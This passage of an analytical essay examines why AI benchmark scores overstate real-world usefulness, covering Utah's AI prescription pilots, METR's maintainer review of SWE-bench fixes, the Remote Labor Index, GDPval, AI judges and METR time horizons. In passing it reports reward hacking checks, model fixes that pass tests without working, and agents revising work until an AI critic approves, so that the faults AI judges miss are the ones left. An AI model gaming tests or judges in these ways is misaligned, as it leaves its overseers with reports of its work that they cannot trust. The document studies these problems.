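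Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time. Slides from the State of Utah give a better comparison, reporting that the clinicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations agreed with them as often as with each other. According to the slides, the system also generally errs on the side of caution, which may help explain why it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter, from January to September. This isn't an error rate, because the system should pass doubtful requests to a doctor. But it does mean that an AI can agree with doctors often and still be of fairly modest use.

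Utah's medical board wants the state's AI prescription pilot stopped, according to Constantin (2026) in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The Utah Department of Commerce responded in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the programme exists to gather evidence in a controlled setting and report it to the legislature. Both positions are reasonable, because learning how a system behaves with real patients requires letting it treat some, and those patients bear the risk.

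A second pilot, which began in October, goes beyond renewals by letting Nolla Health's AI issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations.

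The stages will catch common mistakes quickly but may miss rare ones. A fault that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of harming none of the first 500 (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Acne cream is a good place to start because this risk may be acceptable, whereas the same plan would be much less reassuring for a heart drug.

Utah's contract with Nolla, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes. The state had to write this down because a model, unlike a human professional, has no licence that covers it. A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose the right to practise, and the court in *Mata* punished the lawyers. Passing the same exam therefore does not make a model accountable in the same way.

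### Robots in simulation and at home

The widest gap in the *AI Index Report 2026* concerns robots. Stanford HAI contrasts 89.4% success on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, with 12% on "real household tasks". Readers could easily conclude that the same robots succeeded in a laboratory and then failed in people's homes.

The 12% appears to come from BEHAVIOR-1K, the other robotics benchmark the index covers, which also runs in simulation and sets realistic household chores in virtual homes. If so, the contrast is between short and long simulated tasks, and robots in actual kitchens might do better or worse than 12%.

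The length of a chore could by itself produce a gap this large. If a chore has 19 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 89.4% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish the whole chore about 12% of the time (0.894¹⁹), which is too rarely to be useful for cleaning a kitchen. Real steps are not independent, and some chores are harder in other ways, but the two success rates could reflect the same level of skill.

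Driverless cars show that AI can do some physical work outside the laboratory. By 2025, Waymo's cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities. Most such services operate where the weather is good, and remote operators can take over when a car gets stuck. The companies limited the job and arranged help for the hard cases, much as Utah has done with prescriptions.

### A review of 28 cases

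Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that such gaps are systematic. Their May 2026 review collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and sorts the failures into three types.

In "proxy displacement", developers treat an easily measured quantity as if it were the thing they care about. For example, an American healthcare algorithm used patients' predicted future costs to estimate how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, those with the same score as white patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. "Temporal collapse" means mistaking good performance now for lasting ability, as when students complete more assignments with ChatGPT but may not do better without it. "Distributional concealment" occurs when a good average hides failures for particular groups or places, as with an X-ray system that works only on images from familiar hospitals.

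The categories are useful, especially the one about time, since few exams or trials check what happens months later. But the cases cannot show how common the problem is, because Mondal and Bhardwaj evidently picked systems that had failed. They do not explain how they chose the cases, but according to the heading of their table, every system scored well on a benchmark and then failed in use.

Some of the cases also have little to do with this argument. The healthcare algorithm, a criminal risk score and a tenant-screening system are not generative AI. In the case about AI-written study notes, the review infers from memory research from 2006 and 2011 that such notes "plausibly" harm learning. The better-documented failures still matter, such as that of Epic's sepsis predictor. It had strong results in the company's own validation and was already widely used in American hospitals, but it missed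 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

### Model, user and setting

In the Oxford trial, the models could identify the conditions, and most of the drop from exam score to practical result occurred in their conversations with users. Sceptics often treat such a drop as a measure of how much the exam exaggerated a model's ability, but the medical evidence doesn't fit that reading well.

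Part of that loss still comes from the model's own limits, because asking good questions is also an ability. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with psychiatric clinicians in simulated consultations. Raters judged the best models more rigorous than the human experts in diagnosis (3.14 against 2.54) but worse at interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). A licensing exam would test diagnosis but not interviewing. On objective measures of clinical competence, the experts beat the strongest specialised medical model by 37 percentage points.

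Results also depend on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The Oxford volunteers got no such benefit. The cases differed too, so the gap between the studies cannot all be attributed to training, but medical students are better able to describe a case and recognise a sensible answer. Hospitals considering a chatbot for their doctors should therefore not expect the same results as companies selling one to patients.

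Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps more than others. Scores on tests of medical knowledge were already close to the maximum in 2024, and AI-assisted legal work improved between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Patient interviewing has improved mainly in systems designed for it, such as AMIE. Without instructions to interview the user, the general-purpose models of July 2026 still tended to give advice before asking questions, so someone using an ordinary chatbot may get much less help than the same model could give.

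Better models will help less with gaps that come from the setting. The doctors in Boston wrote more practical and economical plans than AMIE, and even a more capable model may lack information about which local clinic has a free appointment or what a patient can afford unless somebody connects it to that information. Utah's rules raise another problem that exam scores can't resolve. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's system needs approval as a medical device.

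## Paid work judged by professionals

Several research teams have tried to test whether clients could use AI's work by having people judge its code, freelance projects and office documents. Their results differ widely. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals on office tasks. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the same model matched paid freelancers on only 1.7% of projects. This gap is a problem for sceptics who expect real work to reveal AI's true level, because it is unclear which figure is right.

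### Code that maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into its code, can reject a fix that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In March 2026 METR published a comparison of maintainers' judgments with the test results. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), which supply 95 of the 500 items.

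Five models had attempted these items, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' fixes, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR added 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix. It asked them to review the fixes as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

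The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though all of them had gone into the projects. Reviewers evidently differ over borderline cases, so METR measured the models against that 68% and not against perfection:

adjusted rate = share of AI fixes accepted / share of human fixes accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, which puts the adjusted rate at about 32%. By this measure, maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

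The adjusted rates may still understate the models' performance. The maintainers may have accepted some of the human fixes because they recognised them from their own projects. If so, the true baseline is lower than 68% and the models' adjusted rates should be higher. Human programmers also usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, whereas each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do, since better instructions or a round of comments might remove many of the faults.

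Maintainers rejected fixes that had poor code quality (such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions), broke something elsewhere, or failed to solve the problem. A programmer can tidy clumsy code in a few minutes, but a fix that passes the tests without working may go unnoticed until it causes trouble. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing fixes did not work. Many of Claude Opus 4's fixes passed tests that earlier models would have failed, and fell short only on code quality, which then improved in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

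It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' verdicts seemed to improve faster than the test scores.

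The study also provides limited evidence on OpenAI's complaint that the benchmark's tests reject good solutions. The 31 fixes that failed the tests covered 27 items, and maintainers would have accepted a failed fix on only one item. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI examined the items its model kept failing, where overly strict tests are most likely.

### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

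The bug fixes in the SWE-bench items that METR used were small, and the human programmer had changed about 17 lines on average. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, wanted to test agents on whole paid projects. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest had taken hundreds of hours.

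In one project, a client wanted to redesign an apartment and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with a 3D model and at least three realistic images, and six furniture layouts. For the chosen layout, the freelancer also had to draw separate plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet. The freelancer reported spending 22 hours on the project, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. An AI agent receives the same files and has to deliver everything without asking the client any questions.

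Three evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The evaluators include trained workers and subject experts, and they spend about 11 minutes on each comparison. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each approved a random 3% of projects would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues checked every piece of work that evaluators had approved, then reassessed a random sample of 50 projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

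In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files (about 18% of deliverables) and incomplete work (36%), including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at audio editing, advertisements and logos, written reports and interactive charts.

The team's own computer-use system stopped those agents after an hour by default, and the average deliverable cost only $2.34 to produce. Brand and Burnham suspected that this setup had understated the models' ability. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup that the team had built by July 2026. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, using the screen and mouse as well as typed commands.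 A second agent checked the work against the brief, as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the second approved or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs more to run.

With this set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. The better set-up probably explains part of the rise since October, but not all of it. Brand and Burnham report that agents already had more time and software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%. Fable 5 also completed 38 projects, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8 with similar tools, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

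Only ten of the 240 projects are public, so leaked answers could explain at most a small part of this progress. Developers may have trained the newer models on similar work, but it is hard to satisfy careful human judges without doing the work well. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months is therefore strong evidence that AI is improving on more than tests that developers can game. But Fable 5 still failed about five projects in six. The Center for AI Safety chose three of the model's deliverables to display, and none would have passed as finished work.

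Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team had assessed only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and later that month a leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page listed a top score of 15.8%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then, so the best agents can probably do more now.

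Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything their success rate rose slightly with the freelancer's hours. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the variety of the projects, which makes human working time a poor guide to difficulty. A skilled person can be quick at transcribing music or playtesting a game, which current agents cannot do, while an agent may take minutes to produce digital art or code that would take a person hours. The Center therefore does not use these projects to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can usually complete.

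### Office tasks chosen from the whole economy

OpenAI selected the work in GDPval by its economic weight. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, they considered occupations whose tasks are at least 60% digital and picked those with the largest total wages, for a total of 44, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and reviewers checked them for realism. In one task, an account manager prepares a quotation for medical equipment, using a price list and international standards that the manager has to find online. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

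The Remote Labor Index team started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that did not suit a standardised test, such as jobs that required talking to clients. It also left out several kinds of writing because AI could already do many of those projects. GDPval includes plenty of such work, and Brand and Burnham describe its tasks as mostly research and writing. The Index consists mainly of projects with visual results.

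Professionals from the relevant occupation graded work on GDPval's 220 public tasks by ranking unlabelled pieces, some by a person and some by a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which pieces came from a model, since Claude's output was often in the first person and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

In the first results, published in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. Later scores from human graders are hard to find. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

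Many recent comparisons use GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval by the firm Artificial Analysis in which an AI model judges the work. The newsletter item *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 leads Fable 5 on GDPval-AA by more than 100 points. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, not with human work. A 100-point lead therefore shows which model the judge prefers, but not whether either model does the job as well as a professional.

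Presentation may have influenced the human graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons involving PowerPoint files but only 14% of those in plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was particularly good at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations than the PowerPoint tasks, so the gap does not prove that appearance affected the grades. Still, an attractive report with a wrong figure could beat a plain, correct one if the grader misses the error.

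A model's work can also lose a comparison and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These reviewers judged the model's work better in 23% of cases, and bad or worse in about 29%. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Since GPT-5 lost no more than 61% of its comparisons, at most about 18% of all its work was unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). About 3% of the losses, or at most about 2% of all tasks, were catastrophic, a category that covered errors such as recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis.

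Such errors mean that somebody has to check the work, which takes up much of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if a professional tries the model first and does the work by hand when the result is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate, and H is the time the professional would take alone. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so using the model makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast.

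On these figures, trying the model first saves time only if it wins more than 28% of comparisons (113.5 / 404). GPT-4o won 12.5%, so it would have slowed people down. A win rate of 74% would make them about 1.8 times as fast. The calculation assumes that reviewers can tell good work from bad, and it leaves out the harm from any serious errors they miss.

### When an AI model does the judging

To save the cost of human judging, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Index that opened both pieces of work, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center set the judge's pass mark so that it approved about as much of earlier models' work as people had, roughly 3.3%. The Center then applied the same judge to two newer models.

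| Model | Approved by people | Approved by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge approved 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people approved 15, so at least 28 of the judge's approvals were mistakes by the human standard. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

A careless judge could miss the faults in GPT-5.5's attempt at the apartment project. The client had asked for a 3D model of the bathroom and realistic images made from it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model was a crude, misshapen block with no surface detail. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in suitable software and look at it from several angles. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges miss such faults because operating professional software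 is one of agents' weakest skills.

The judge's pass mark had worked for weaker models, whose work often had obvious faults, but not once the work became more polished. The critic in the new set-up may have made this worse, because agents revised their work until this other AI model approved it. That would remove the faults AI models detect and leave the ones they miss, so an AI judge that misses similar faults would score the work too highly.

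OpenAI's automated judge for GDPval agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures are modest, since two judges picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI's judge, a version of GPT-5, was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's strongest models. Average agreement does not show whether a judge's mistakes mostly favour one side, as they did on the Index. Scores from automated judges are therefore better suited to ranking models than to measuring how much professional work the models can do.

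### Why the levels differ so much

The three sets of results come from different work and different standards.

| | Maintainer study | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Fixes to three Python projects | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D projects | Mostly research, reports and spreadsheets |
| Average size | About 17 changed lines | 29 hours of human work | 7 hours of human work |
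| Standard for success | A maintainer would accept it | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's work | A professional prefers it to a colleague's work |
| Result | About 32% (five models, 2024–25) | 1.7% (GPT-5) | 39% (GPT-5) |

The gap between the last two columns persisted in newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, counting ties, and 2.5% on the Index, though with different reasoning settings. Index evaluators could pass work that looked a little worse than the freelancer's if it met the brief, while the same work would probably lose a comparison on GDPval. Stricter judging on the Index therefore cannot explain the gap.

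The choice of tasks explains much more. The Index consists largely of projects that produce images, sound and 3D models, which agents find hard to check for faults. A single project may also require a dozen files, any one of which can ruin the result. Leaving out writing that AI could already do was also bound to lower the score. If one project in five had been a writing job and GPT-5 could do half of these, its rate would have been about 11% instead of 1.7% (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.017).

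A newer benchmark, *GDPx*, shows the same effect. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake because AI's revenue will come from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price. They chose eleven such fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, and the best model scored 12% in November 2026. These fields make sense for comparing the leading models, but the score is little evidence of how well AI does ordinary office work. Neither 12% nor 74% measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

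The set-up also affects the results. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points just by telling it to check its files for formatting errors. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving it to work out where to find the data and how to approach the task. GDPval and the Index normally supply this information, but an employee often has to find it. That is more of a problem for GDPval than for the Index, because a freelancer on a one-off job usually starts with little more than a brief.

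In all three studies, the work ends once it is judged. Letting models revise their work would probably raise their success rates, while counting faults that appear only in use would lower them. The studies also leave out tasks that depend on confidential records, teamwork or unwritten knowledge, and such tasks make up much of many jobs. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even if models scored near-perfectly, professionals would still have work, but would spend more of their time planning tasks for AI and checking the results.

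## Task-length measurements and how far they carry over to company work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index count how many projects in a set an AI can do well enough. METR instead fixes a success rate and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds that often. Its chart of the results is among the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and critics have questioned almost every part of it.

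### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a human would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures task length. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).

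The AI agent tries each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR looks for reward hacking, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score of any suspicious attempt. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian write the curve as

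log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how much its odds worsen each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon of 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). With t in minutes, these two points give an α of about 4.01 and a β of about 0.565. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and it puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

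METR times people who are new to each task, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An employee who knows the project might finish much sooner. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most office work. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

### Reliability over many steps

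The 80% horizon is much shorter partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete all ten 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never fixes a mistake. If it caught and fixed half its errors, its success rate on the ten-step job would rise from 60% to about 78% (0.975¹⁰). Small improvements in checking can therefore greatly increase the success rate on long tasks.

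Accumulating errors don't fully explain the difference between the two horizons. If an agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5). GPT-5's was less than a fifth, so it must have failed some short tasks for reasons other than their length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

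Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If the chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would have all succeeded or all failed. The actual figure was 83%. Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, but a user who learns which jobs an agent can do may get better results than the average.

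Other tests have found agents less consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each one five times. They measured the consistency of the outcomes as

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

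where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and only 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

The models had become much more accurate, but their overall reliability had improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most coped well with faults such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The stated confidence of newer models matched their accuracy better on average. On GAIA, though, it was no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, which is what someone deciding what to check most needs to know. Newer models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

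The consistency measure understates progress in one respect. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, which falls as the agent begins to succeed occasionally. The study also covers only two benchmarks, each with one scaffold. But it advises that an agent working alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person reviews, and that advice doesn't depend on the exact scores.

### The trend up to November 2026

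METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but by August 2025 they seemed to be growing faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets.

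The slowdown had not arrived by 20 November, when METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

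| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. It still fits the trend. Going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes about four doublings, or 15 months at the reported rate, which is roughly the time between GPT-5's release and the November update.

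People who follow AI closely have tended to underestimate its progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March the forecast already felt much too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

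METR's task-length measurements are some of the best evidence against the claim that AI progress is mostly hype, but they mainly cover one kind of work. Nearly all of METR's original tasks are verifiable, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind.

### Tasks that call for judgement

For the November update, METR also tested models on work with no answer key. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

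"Not useful" could describe a near miss or a hopeless design, so the verdict doesn't show how far the models have to go. It also reflects the standards of one specialist organisation, whose staff design evaluations. Even so, the contrast with week-long programming tasks is large. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the reliability study, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

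Some judgements also take longer to check than others. A researcher choosing the next experiment in a series may know within hours whether the choice was good, but someone deciding what a new evaluation should measure may not find out for months. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so models may improve faster at choosing experiments than at deciding what to study.

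### Weaknesses of the measurement

METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The January update raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but METR wrote that the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks.

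With so few failures, the horizon depends on a handful of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks extend the range to address this, but the times humans need for them are largely estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive.

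Many of the earlier human times were also estimates. METR had too few valid human completions for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's judgement instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual workers typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores the time people spent on failed attempts. Accounting for those attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28–47%. None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%, since an error that affects every model equally doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could change more if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

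The shape of the curve is another assumption. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era and hardly changes the results for the strongest models. But longer tasks might contain another flat stretch, where a small gain in ability would raise the horizon a lot, or a steep one, where even a real gain would barely raise it.

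In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two for video-understanding tasks and for a broad range of job tasks, and the Remote Labor Index found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, but it treats those horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as universal constants.

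A developer could also train for METR's tasks without seeing them. METR keeps some of the tasks private and does its own tuning on a separate set. But the kinds of task it uses are public, and a company can build thousands of similar software exercises for reinforcement learning. The horizon would then grow faster than the model's ability on other work. The measurement is weakest for tasks of eight hours or more. METR has only 31 of these, so a model that learned to do three more would raise its success rate on them by about ten percentage points.

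Measured horizons may understate what agents can do on some work. Cotra describes agents completing parts of very well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, and doing better than their horizons suggested.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well its models handle its employees' work, and Google included similar data in a document accompanying one of its Gemini 4 models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares both with forecasts based on METR's chart. He reports that at 80% success the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, predicted horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

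Naam also forecasts an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable AI at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which puts the 80% horizons for work at those companies at about 12 and 9 minutes. A year earlier, GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 25 minutes. If these numbers mean what they appear to, models that can finish a week-long programming task half the time would succeed less than 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks in ordinary work at OpenAI.

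### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because METR had not measured every recent model, the forecasts relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing. It estimates each AI's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that an AI does well on tests that are easy relative to its ability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if each shares a test with a third model.

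The units of the index have no everyday meaning. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. A forecaster converts such a score into hours by finding how ECI scores relate to METR horizons in models that have both, then applying that relationship to newer models. The result is subject to the errors of both measures and assumes that the old relationship still holds.

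That assumption could fail if models improve unevenly. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a forecast based on Astra's overall score may overstate its horizon. The effect is probably modest. If four points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, using the overall score of 166 instead of the software score of 164 would lengthen the forecast by about 40%, which is far too little to explain a 33-fold gap.

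The choice of model matters more. Naam's ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's internal result with a forecast for the same model, while the ratio of 133 uses a forecast for the best model from any company. The lower ratio is fairer and roughly matches METR's own measurement. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its results fall off with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon would be a little over seven hours, about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A large gap therefore remains even without the index.

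### Whether the comparison is fair

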